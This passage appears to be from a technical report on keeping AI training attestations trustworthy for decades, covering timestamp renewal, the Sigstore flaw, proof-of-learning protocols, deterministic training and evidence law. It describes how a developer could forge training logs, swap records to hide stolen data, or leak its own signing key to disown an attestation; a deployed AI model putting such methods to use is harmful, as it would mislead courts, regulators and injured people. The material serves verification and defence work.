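One timestamp can cover any number of files through a hash tree, and an archive can delete one file without harming the evidence for the others. That helps if the developer has to erase somebody's records.

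Renewing a hash tree takes more work, but it is practical. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would take 23 days to rehash the two-petabyte training transcript from the earlier example, and 100 such cores would take under six hours.

A developer that gives its data to an outside archive will probably encrypt it first. The timestamps then cover the encrypted bytes, so the archive can't switch to stronger encryption later without losing the evidence. Gondrom and colleagues also warn that somebody might find a different key or algorithm that decrypts the same file to something else. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping the data and sending the archive only hashes made with a secret random string. The developer would then have to do any rehashing itself. The archive wouldn't need to trust it, because a court that sees the data can check both the old and new hashes.

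### One attestation from 2026 to 2051

Suppose the patient whose tumor appears in 2049 brings his case before a court in 2051, and the developer wants to show how it trained the model in October 2026. In October 2026 it gave an archive a package containing:

- the quotes from the Intel and NVIDIA chips, with their certificates
- that week's revocation lists, firmware statements and reference measurements
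- the source code C, the dataset D and the finished weights M

In this invented history, the archive replaces RSA in 2031 because of progress on quantum computers, and SHA-256 in 2041 because it is weakening. The new signatures use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions.

| Date | What the archive hashes | New timestamp | What it adds to the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Every file in the package, with SHA-256 | T₁, signed with 4,096-bit RSA | The package, its hash tree, and T₁ with the authority's certificates and revocation lists |
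| 2031 | T₁ with its certificates and latest revocation lists, using SHA-256 | T₂, signed with SLH-DSA | The latest lists for T₁, and T₂ with its certificates and lists |
| 2041 | Every file in the package again, plus T₁ and T₂ with their latest lists, using SHA3-512 | T₃, signed with a version of SLH-DSA built on SHA-3 | The latest lists for T₂, a new hash tree, and T₃ with its certificates and lists |

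In 2041 the archive calculates, for each file d,

h′ = H(H(d) + H(T₁, T₂))

where + joins two hashes end to end, and combines the results into a new tree.

The archive should store the certificates and revocation lists inside the timestamp they belong to, so that the next timestamp covers them. The standard also has a separate field for them, but no timestamp protects that field.

The package must include D and M themselves because the quotes contain only hashes of them. If SHA-256 failed, those hashes would no longer tie the quotes to one dataset and one model. An archive that had kept only the quotes could not rehash D and M with a different hash function.

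In 2051 the court works backward:

1. It checks T₃ with current software, which shows that the package, T₁ and T₂ all existed in 2041.
2. Nobody could forge T₂ in 2041, so T₂ is genuine and T₁ existed in 2031.
3. Nobody could forge the RSA signature in 2031, so T₁ is genuine and the package existed in October 2026.
4. The court checks the quotes against the certificates and lists of October 2026.

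The court needs expert evidence for steps 2 and 3, because it has to know when each algorithm's signatures became forgeable. Suppose experts discover in 2045 that somebody could already forge RSA signatures in 2030. The court can no longer rely on T₁, but T₂ still shows that the package existed in 2031. That would be early enough if P-256 signatures became forgeable in 2032, but not if they became forgeable in 2029.

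The example has only three timestamps because it assumes the authorities' certificates last ten years. If the certificates expired sooner, the archive would need extra renewals in between.

### Renewal depends on warning

Renewing on a fixed schedule doesn't protect against sudden failures. Suppose each new timestamp uses a fresh algorithm with a 3% chance per year (the invented figure used earlier) of becoming forgeable without anyone noticing. The chain always depends on one such algorithm, so its chance of surviving 25 years is 0.97²⁵ = 0.47, the same as for a single algorithm without renewal. If two-thirds of failures came with enough warning to renew in time, the yearly risk would fall to 1% and the chance of survival would rise to 0.78.

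An archive can also protect itself by getting two timestamps at each renewal, under unrelated algorithms. A forger must then break both before the next renewal. With renewals every five years and the full 3% risk for each algorithm, the chance of survival over 25 years is

(1 − (1 − 0.97⁵)²)⁵ = 0.90

The same precaution makes sense for hash functions. If SHA-256 failed completely and without warning, every timestamp, log and blockchain that relied on it would fail too. Hashing each file with both SHA-256 and SHA3-512 from the start takes little extra work.

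Cryptographers had years of warning before older hash functions were broken in practice. They found weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and the first full collision in 2004. For SHA-1, they described an attack in 2005 and carried one out in 2017. In both cases the attacker had to prepare the two matching files together, so the attacks wouldn't help a developer find a second file to match one it had timestamped years earlier.

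If Valsorda is right about 256-bit elliptic curves, the public had almost no warning before December 2026 and still doesn't know when they were broken. A developer with P-256 quotes from earlier in the year should timestamp them at once. If nobody could forge P-256 signatures before October, a timestamp from September is early enough. A timestamp from mid-December proves less, but it still rules out forgery by anyone who learns the method later, a group that may eventually include most people with a motive to forge.

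The court would also have to ask whether the developer was among the few who knew the method early. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the undisclosed weaknesses, also train large models. If P-256 is one of the affected algorithms, the earliest plausible break date for their attestation quotes is the day their researchers or models found the method. There is no sign that either company has forged anything, but an outsider would want those quotes to have timestamps from before that day.

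These emergency timestamps shouldn't depend on a 256-bit elliptic curve either. The court also has to be selective about which timestamping authorities it accepts. If it accepts 20 and one of them signs with a broken algorithm, a forger will fake timestamps from that one.

### What a timestamp can't repair

A timestamp doesn't show that an attestation was true when it was made. A developer that extracts a key from its own server in October 2026 can forge a quote and have it timestamped the same day. Renewing that timestamp until 2051 preserves the forgery as well as it would an honest quote. Renewal also preserves a false proof made with a trapdoor that somebody kept from the start.

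A dishonest developer could also timestamp several contradictory attestations and later reveal whichever one helped it in a dispute. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company record a hash of every document it creates in a daily log and timestamp the log, which would show whether any documents had since disappeared. A regulator could similarly require a numbered log of every attestation for a model, so that a court could demand to see them all.

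Some evidence is created between the break date and the disclosure date, when people still think it is sound. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight signing keys belonging to the certificate issuer eMudhra were each small enough to fit in a single byte. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight from the public certificates in less than a second. The keys were on P-384, the curve AMD uses for its quotes, and the curve itself was not broken. Anyone could have guessed the keys since their creation in April 2025, so even a timestamp from that month wouldn't show that a signature made with one of them was genuine.

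Certificate Transparency limited the damage. In its default settings, Chrome accepts only website certificates that appear in public logs. The logs contained none from these keys, so Chrome would have rejected any forged certificate. Helme adds that a lot of other software never checks the logs. Two of the eight keys were for signing software, so Chrome's check didn't cover them.

A regulator could apply Chrome's rule to training by refusing any attestation that the developer didn't log within, say, a week of the training run. Somebody who became able to forge attestations in 2031 then couldn't produce a convincing one for a 2026 run. As with forward-secure keys, a developer would have to plan its fraud in advance.

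The timestamp must also cover the right data. Buchanan published a photo of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. The photo used C2PA, a standard for recording where images come from, which lets the signer leave parts of a file out of the hash. Buchanan had left out the entire file, so the authority had timestamped the hash of an empty string. An attestation could have a similar gap if its hash omitted part of the training data.

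Finally, somebody has to do the renewals. If the developer goes bankrupt in 2030 and nobody renews the package's timestamp before RSA fails in 2033, a new timestamp in 2035 can show only that the package existed by 2035. Renewal requires no secret key, so a regulator or insurer with a copy of the package could do it. If they had only hashes, they could renew the timestamps but couldn't replace the hash function. There is good reason to give the job to someone other than the developer, because a developer that expects to lose a lawsuit may want its evidence to lapse.

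### Wrapping an old quote in a newer proof

A developer might try to renew an old quote by making a hash-based proof about it. In 2035, for example, it could publish a STARK proving that it has a quote for model M with a valid signature under Intel's certificates. The proof would be sound, but it would not establish when the quote was signed. Anyone who had been able to forge P-256 signatures since 2031 could forge a quote and make an equally valid proof about it.

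If the developer had made and timestamped the STARK in 2028, the timestamp would have supplied the missing date. Timestamping the quote itself would have been a simpler way to supply it. The STARK could still hide which machines the developer used, or replace a thousand quotes with one short file.

A new proof of the training itself doesn't rely on the old signature. If the developer still has D, C and the intermediate weights, it can prove in 2035 that they lead to M, and the proof is as strong as one made in 2026. But the proof takes a very large amount of computation for a large model, and it doesn't show when the training took place, so an inspector couldn't use it to tell whether the model predates a treaty.

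### Preservation services in Europe

European companies can already pay a supervised provider to renew evidence. eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and related services, created this category of provider. Its Article 34, *Qualified preservation service for qualified electronic signatures*, requires methods that can keep a signature trustworthy "beyond the technological validity period". The European Commission set detailed rules for these services in September 2025. According to the rules' first recital, reproduced in Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen* (2025), the services ensure the integrity, authenticity, proof of existence and accessibility of what they preserve.

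The European standards body ETSI has written requirements for the providers, first published as ETSI (2019) and later revised as ETSI (2025). The first edition has sections on monitoring cryptography for signs of weakness, strengthening old evidence, moving evidence between providers, and planning for a provider's closure. According to slides from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2019), a qualified service must also preserve whatever a later reader needs to decide whether a signature was qualified.

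A qualified signature needs a certificate from a supervised European provider, so an enclave quote, which relies on a chipmaker's certificate, doesn't qualify. The developer could instead put a qualified electronic seal, the corporate equivalent of a signature, on the whole package and pay a service to preserve the seal. ETSI's standard also covers preserving data that has no signature. If a qualified authority issues the timestamp, EU law presumes that its date is accurate.

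Tools for renewing evidence also exist. The Italian company Namirial sells a certified preservation service, according to Biometric Update's *Namirial wants QES to last forever, Sumsub launches next-gen e-signature*. In Germany, preservation software follows a government guideline called TR-ESOR, which the European Commission (2022) cites as a working example. Developers can write their own software with Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, part of a free programming library that supports both kinds of renewal.

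In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that certain Infineon chips generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that made them much easier to factor. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained such chips, some of them since 2014. The researchers estimated that factoring one 2,048-bit key would take about 140 years of single-core processor time, which an attacker could rent for tens of thousands of dollars. Estonia suspended the affected certificates in November 2017 and moved the cards to elliptic-curve keys.

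Estonian signature files already included a dated confirmation from a central server, so a signature from 2016 could still be trusted even if the card's key was broken in 2018, provided nobody had discovered the pattern by 2016. The researchers' announcement couldn't establish that nobody had.

Estonia's older signature format, DDOC, relies on SHA-1. The government published a free program called TeRa that searches a computer for DDOC files and puts each one into a new container with a fresh timestamp. Because the new timestamp covers the whole original file, it protects the file even if SHA-1 or the old signature fails.

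### The Sigstore flaw of 2026

Sigstore, a free system for signing software, avoids long-lived signing keys. A user logs in, gets a certificate valid for about ten minutes, signs a file and throws the key away. Anyone who checks the signature later relies on a timestamp or an entry in a public log called Rekor to confirm that the user signed within those ten minutes. This design is attractive for training evidence because nobody has to guard a key for decades.

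On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that let an expired certificate sign new files indefinitely. The signature scheme Ed25519 accepts a signature (R, s) if

s·B = R + k·A

where B is a fixed point on the curve, A is the public key, and k is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. With A = 0, the term k·A disappears whatever the message is, so a signature in which R and s are both zero is valid for every file.

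An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the signature within the ten minutes, then attach both to new files years later. The timestamp would be genuine, but it covers only the signature, not the file. Timestamping the document and signature together, as Bayer and colleagues advised in 1992, would have prevented this.

A developer attesting to its own training wouldn't need to steal a token. It could have registered the zero key under its own name in 2026 and decided in 2037 which training record to attach. Chainguard, a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

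Several Sigstore programs also failed to check dates correctly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the Go version didn't check whether a signature's timestamp fell within the validity period of certain long-lived keys. Corgea's *Sigstore Java has a vulnerability with bundle verification of integratedTime* describes a bug in the Java version that let someone who had stolen a temporary key reuse an old certificate. Users can recover from such mistakes by checking their files again with corrected software, as Corgea advises. But if a timestamp from 2026 didn't cover the training record, a software update in 2037 can't add it.

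## What is left if an attestation could since have been forged?

Suppose the developer of the radiation tool never timestamped its quote from October 2026, and somebody gained the ability to forge P-256 signatures in 2031. A court that examines the quote in 2040 can't tell it from a forgery. The developer may still have the dataset, code and weights that the quote described, and somebody outside the company may remember checking the quote. How far these can replace the quote depends mostly on what people saved in 2026.

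### Proving the run again, or repeating part of it

A developer can still make a new proof of training in 2037 if it kept the dataset, the code, the random seeds and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. If an outsider has held hashes of all these files since 2026, the outsider can check that the developer hasn't altered them.

An enclave quote can't be remade from an archive, because it records what one chip measured while the training ran. An enclave started in 2037 could sign a statement that it had read the archived files, but this wouldn't show that training on D produced M. To attest to that, the enclave would have to run the training again.

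Proving or repeating a whole run takes a great deal of computation for a large model. An examiner can instead load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one, and compare the results. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a protocol in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves the weights every k steps, together with the settings, a list of the records used in each step, and hashes of those records. The examiner repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, since a faked segment is likely to be among them. She accepts a segment if her weights end up within a set distance of the saved ones.

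The protocol suits disputes that arise late. Jia and colleagues describe "lazy verification", in which the developer publishes only hashes of its data and hands over the data if somebody asks. They also suggest timestamping the log and encrypting it with the verifier's public key before publishing it. Publishing the encrypted log would be unwise if it contains weights that must stay secret until 2055, but a developer can publish a hash of the log instead.

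The segments have to be short. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier from the same starting weights, with the records in the same order. Tiny rounding differences grew until the two finished models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. After a single step, the difference was 0.1%. An examiner who repeats the entire run on ordinary hardware and compares only the final weights therefore learns almost nothing.

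### How to fake a training log

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle who owns a model, so they required only that faking a log cost at least as much as training. A developer facing a large damages claim might be willing to pay more than that. In any case, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that later work found ways to forge a log that passes verification for less than honest training costs.

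Many of these attacks use choices that the protocol leaves to the developer. The developer can choose "random" starting weights that are close to the finished model, or invent records that push the weights in the direction it wants. The examiner's tolerance also leaves room for cheating. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that she sets it above the ordinary hardware noise but well below the distance between independently trained models.

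The most worrying attack for a court replaces records in a training log with others that produce nearly the same updates, leaving the weights almost unchanged. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes this attack. A developer that had trained on stolen medical records might use it to produce a log that lists only licensed ones.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data: no feasible amount of computing should let a developer pass off a false dataset. They take away the choice of starting weights and record order by deriving both from a seed

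s = H(H(d₁) + H(d₂) + … + H(dₙ) + r)

where + joins values end to end and r is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs. Changing one record changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order. The old checkpoints then no longer fit, so a developer with a false dataset would have to find another run that ends at the same model.

Their other main test relies on memorization. A language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. An examiner can therefore check whether each checkpoint fits the data supposedly used just before it. She can do this by running the model without training it, and a sample of 1% of the records is enough. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. On GPT-2, the tests exposed a log made by joining two separate runs and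 another with invented checkpoints between real ones.

The memory test can't find records that the log leaves out, because the examiner doesn't know what to look for. Repeating a segment does reveal extra data, but only if she picks the right segment. If a fraction f of the segments is false and she repeats k of them at random, she finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the training segments are false, a verifier who repeats 59 chosen at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, her chance is about 6%. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which may involve very little data. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. A developer could use the method to defend a claim about most of a dataset, but not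 to show that one patient's record was absent.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check a sample of the steps during the training itself, so the developer doesn't have to store every checkpoint. A program on the developer's computers does the following at each step:

1. It records a short fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide each adjustment) and hashes of the data.
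2. After the step, it records the new fingerprint and hash.
3. It hashes the record so far to decide whether to check this step. About 1% of steps come up, and the developer can't predict which.
4. If the step comes up, the program repeats it and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one by a hash, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

The fingerprint covers only part of the information in the weights. But to change the model without changing the fingerprint, a developer has to alter many weights at once, so checking a few randomly chosen weights will probably reveal the change.

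For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the program made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use 1.11 times as much memory. In tests, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The repeated steps alone would have about a 95% chance of catching a cheat who falsified 300 steps, and a 1% chance if the cheat falsified only one. A later reader can also search the record for a particular passage, because the record contains hashes of every short stretch of the declared text.

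As lasting evidence, this certificate has the same weakness as an enclave quote. The keys change at every step, but the chain starts with a signature by a permanent key. Anyone who obtained that key in 2031 could build a complete false chain and date it 2026. The fast version also relies on white-box cryptography, which disguises the program's code to protect its secrets on the developer's own computer. Researchers broke the original white-box design in 2004. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't break theirs, and they offer a slower version that uses cryptographic proofs instead.

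A certificate is much stronger if someone outside the company receives it during training. Liu and Sharma built a public website that checks the records developers send during a run and stores the result. If the website's operator timestamps the records on arrival, a key stolen in 2031 won't help anyone forge records of a run from 2026.

### What an archive of checkpoints costs

To repeat a segment exactly, an examiner needs the optimizer's state as well as the weights. A common arrangement uses 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters then takes up

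70 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes = 0.98 terabytes

so a thousand checkpoints take up about one petabyte. The data adds little. Fifteen trillion tokens (the units of text a model reads) at four bytes each come to 60 terabytes.

In 2025, Amazon charged about $1 per terabyte per month for its cheapest archive storage, from which files take hours to retrieve, and about $22 for storage that can be read at once. If those prices stayed the same, the thousand checkpoints would cost:

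| Storage | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, one copy | $118,000 | $294,000 |
| Archive, two copies | $235,000 | $588,000 |
| Immediately readable, one copy | $2.6 million | $6.5 million |

Meta reported using 6.4 million chip-hours to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which would cost about $13 million at $2 per hour. Keeping one archive copy for 25 years would add just over 2% to that. For a trillion-parameter model, an archive copy would cost $4.2 million over the same period. A company that can afford to train such models can also afford to archive the evidence, so cost is a poor reason to delete it.

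Saving more checkpoints makes each segment shorter and cheaper to repeat. With 1,000 checkpoints, repeating 59 segments of the $13 million run would cost about $755,000. With 10,000, repeating 59 segments would cost a tenth of that, but the archive would cost ten times as much as with 1,000. A developer that expects few disputes should save fewer checkpoints and accept that any examination will be expensive.

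Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by choosing the segments in advance. After each pass over the data, the developer publishes one hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. The developer then selects a few segments using randomness that didn't exist when the hash was published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests on very small models, with at most 500,000 parameters. A court in 2040 could still repeat the surviving segments, but it couldn't pick new ones if a witness raised doubts about a particular week of the run.

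### Old arithmetic on new chips

By 2040 an examiner will probably have different chips from the ones that trained the model, and different chips round numbers differently. In the 16-bit format called half precision, the largest number is 65,504, and near that size the format can represent only multiples of 32. As a result,

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

but

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

because the sum in the second pair of brackets rounds back to −65,504. A chip that adds thousands of numbers in parallel chooses its own order. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, gave two NVIDIA chips a similar sum whose exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0.

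An examiner with new chips could allow for this by widening the tolerance, but a forger could exploit that. The examiner could also keep some of the original machines. The developer shouldn't be the one to keep them, since a stored machine from 2026 is what it would need to extract an old attestation key.

Software that imitates the old chips avoids that problem. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add, and wrote a program that reproduces their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips exactly in all 100,000 random tests. The program is slow, but an examiner needs to repeat only a few segments. It doesn't yet cover other operations, such as attention in language models, so it can't replay a whole training step. A developer could help future examiners by archiving detailed measurements of how its chips behave while it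 still has them.

The cleanest solution is to train in a way that gives the same result on any chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules and the order of the data, and published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. A forger therefore has no tolerance to exploit, and a swapped record would almost certainly change the hash.

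Donaghy and colleagues' method was about five times slower than well-optimized ordinary training. Based on their figures, repeating one step on a single H100 would take about 15 minutes, and the 100 steps between two checkpoints about a day. The software library that sets the arithmetic rules belongs to their company, Gensyn, so a later examiner would need an archived copy or a precise description of those rules.

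Large developers already have some of what this needs. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end, so repeating a run gives the same result. That doesn't guarantee the same result on a different chip. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says PyTorch, the most common training software, doesn't guarantee this either, and its exact results can change even between versions. An examiner repeating a deterministic run would still need the original type of chip and the original software, or something that imitates both.

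### Somebody who checked at the time

An inspector who checked the quote live in October 2026 can testify that it was valid and contained the random number she had just sent. But by 2055, when a court might decide the latent-injury case, she may have forgotten the details or died.

She should therefore write down what she did and keep the record where the developer can't reach it. The record needs the date, her random number, the result of each check, and a hash of the quote and every file she examined. Without those hashes, the record would show that the developer passed a check in 2026, but not that the file now before the court is the one that passed. A regulator that checks many developers could timestamp a list of its checks each week using two unrelated algorithms.

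The developer could still have signed a false quote while she waited if it had already extracted its machine's key in 2026. An inspector who stood in the data center and saw closed, running machines could rule out more than one who worked over the internet.

American courts normally exclude written statements by people who don't testify, but Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for records that an organization routinely makes at the time of the events they describe. An inspector's log could qualify if she made an entry for every check, but a note she wrote years later for the lawsuit would not. Since 2017, a separate exception for very old documents has covered only those from before 1998.

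### How American courts authenticate machine records

Rule 901 requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. For a machine's output, they can describe the process that made it and show that the process gives accurate results. This standard is low, and the other side can still argue that the item is fake. The jury then decides how much weight to give it.

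Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can often replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by a reliable electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data confirmed by digital identification, usually by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

In 2040, an expert could use Rule 902(14) to certify that the file in court is identical to the one on the developer's archive disk, but the certificate wouldn't show when somebody put the file there. Rule 902(13) is harder to use, because the expert would have to certify that the process gives an accurate result. She could honestly say that Intel's system produced reliable quotes in 2026, but not that a valid P-256 signature in 2040 means an Intel chip signed the file. The developer would need its archive logs or a witness to supply the missing evidence.

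Rule 901 also lets a court accept an item that is at least 20 years old if it was found where a genuine one would probably be and nothing about its condition raises suspicion. An attestation quote from 2026 would be old enough in 2046, but a publicly broken signature scheme is an obvious reason for suspicion.

American rule-makers have tried to update these rules for AI with Proposed Rule 707, which would have required machine output to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. The committee reviewed the proposal on 7 May 2026, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). It declined to advance the proposal and, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), planned a small conference on it for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports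 that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The rule would probably make little difference to an attestation quote because, according to Bloomberg Law, it covers output resembling an expert's opinion. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports that the law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules mostly suffice and already let courts deter and detect forgeries. That is plausible for a faked photograph, which an expert can examine for flaws. But a quote signed with a stolen key has no such flaws, so the court would have to detect the forgery by establishing who had the file and when.

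### Who loses when the evidence becomes doubtful

Under Article 41 of eIDAS, European courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the right date and that the data has not changed since, though the other side can try to prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to a genuine qualified timestamp, so it gives little help if anyone can now forge the authority's signature and nobody renewed the timestamp.

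Under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive, if an injured person presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes that point excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is at least likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

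Suppose the patient who was burned in 2034 sues in June 2037. She says the tool overdosed her because the developer had trained it on records with mislabeled dose units. The developer answers that it corrected the labels before training and that the hospital entered the wrong settings. It offers an attestation quote from 2026 whose dataset hash matches the corrected records.

Suppose her experts find that the tool makes the kind of error that mislabeled units would cause. The court decides that she has shown a likely defect and that the system is too complex for her to prove more, so it presumes the defect. The developer has to rebut the presumption, and its best evidence is a quote that anyone could have forged since 2031. An honest developer could lose for this reason alone. If it had kept its checkpoints, it could let a court-appointed expert rerun some training segments with the corrected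 data.

Now suppose the developer is lying, and the genuine quote matches the mislabeled records. This time the patient needs the quote, and a former employee gives her a copy. The developer says somebody forged it after 2031, and she can't disprove this from the file. Her best option is to ask the court to order the developer to disclose the dataset and the checkpoints. If the developer has them and refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it deleted them years ago, before any duty to keep them applied, it has nothing to disclose, and she has to persuade the court with expert tests alone.

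In an American court, the patient generally has to prove the defect herself, without a comparable presumption. Losing the quote would hurt an honest developer less there, because the developer could still win if her proof fell short. The loss would hurt her more in the second version. She could demand the developer's files through discovery, but a federal court would usually not punish the developer for deleting electronic files before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. If the developer deleted them after that point, the judge could tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the developer only if it meant to keep the evidence from her.

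Which side loses therefore depends on what each side has to prove. In both places, a dishonest developer may be better off if old quotes become doubtful and old checkpoints disappear. A regulator could remove this advantage by requiring developers to deposit a hash of the full training archive and to keep the archive for as long as someone can sue.

### Records that both sides hold

Governments can settle some questions without relying on signatures that might later be forged. In the earlier example of a 2028 agreement that lets states keep their existing models, each state could hand over a list of hashes on the day the agreement takes effect, one for each model it wants to keep, made with a secret random string. Each delegation would take a copy home. If inspectors find a powerful model in 2036, the host government reveals the string, and the inspectors use it to hash the model and look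 for the result in their copy of the list. Because they kept that copy themselves, they don't have to trust a chipmaker or a timestamp authority.

If the two copies differ, each government can accuse the other of changing its list. A third copy held by the agreement's secretariat would usually settle the dispute. Chemical weapons inspections have a similar safeguard, since the inspected state may keep part of every sample the inspectors take.

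A list of hashes shows that a model existed, but not how the state trained it. To learn that, the inspectors need the training archive, which no government will hand to a rival. The two sides could keep the archive in a vault in the host country, with one lock for each side. They could also encrypt the disks and split the key. One side would hold a random string R and the other would hold K + R, where K is the key and + means adding the bits without carrying. Either string alone reveals nothing about K, however much computing power its holder has.

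Both sides would put their own seals on the vault. IAEA inspectors already seal containers of nuclear material and later check whether anyone has opened them, but a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated more than 200 types of seal with simple tools. Defeating a seal matters less for digital files than for plutonium, because the hashes would reveal a swapped file. A state that broke in could still destroy the disks, but keeping copies in a second vault in another country would protect against that.

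When a dispute arises, somebody has to open the archive and repeat parts of the run without letting either side copy the data. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on a cluster that both sides trust and that isn't connected to any network. The developer would share the full files only with that cluster and otherwise disclose only hashes. An inspectorate that plans for 2036 should also store some of the original chips under joint custody, so that the old arithmetic can be reproduced and the host can't extract the chips' keys in the meantime.

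### When a leak helps the signer

A leaked key also lets people disown what they really signed. People have already debated this in the case of email. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail server signs each message so that the recipient's server can detect a faked sender. The check happens on delivery, but the signature stays on the message. If a thief steals a mailbox years later, anyone can use the signatures to confirm that the emails are real. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019) say in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* that this has made email dumps potent weapons.

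In November 2020 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that Google change its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a valid signature would no longer prove that a stolen email was genuine. Green wanted this because the senders had never agreed to sign permanent evidence against themselves. Delivery would still work, since servers check new mail with the current key.

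Gunn and colleagues showed that an enclave can let someone prove what was said in a conversation designed to be deniable. The messaging app Signal lets either person in a conversation fabricate a convincing transcript, so neither can prove to outsiders what the other wrote. But if one of them runs the app's protocol inside an enclave, the chip can sign what it received, and an outsider who trusts the chipmaker will believe it. If that chip's key later leaked, the outsider would again have only one person's word.

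A training attestation should be hard to disown, so a developer with something to hide has a motive to do what Green proposed and publish the signing key. Suppose it trained on stolen records in 2026 and gave a regulator a truthful quote before anyone knew that the records were stolen. In 2031 it could extract the key from its own server, post it anonymously, and argue in court that anybody could have made the quote. Nobody could easily prove that the leak was deliberate. A public break of P-256 would give every developer the same excuse without having to leak a key.

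The developer's claim that a quote was forged is less plausible if the model M is secret. A forger needs the correct hash of M, and someone who has never had the weights can't calculate it, so a quote with that hash came from someone who had either the model or an earlier quote. The developer can still say that the forger copied the hash of M from a genuine quote and changed only the hash of the dataset.

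Recipients of attestations can do more to protect themselves. A regulator can timestamp each quote on arrival and require a company officer to sign a sworn statement containing the same hashes and file it in person. The officer can't later claim that someone forged that statement with a leaked key, and under US rules of evidence a company's own statement is generally admissible against it.
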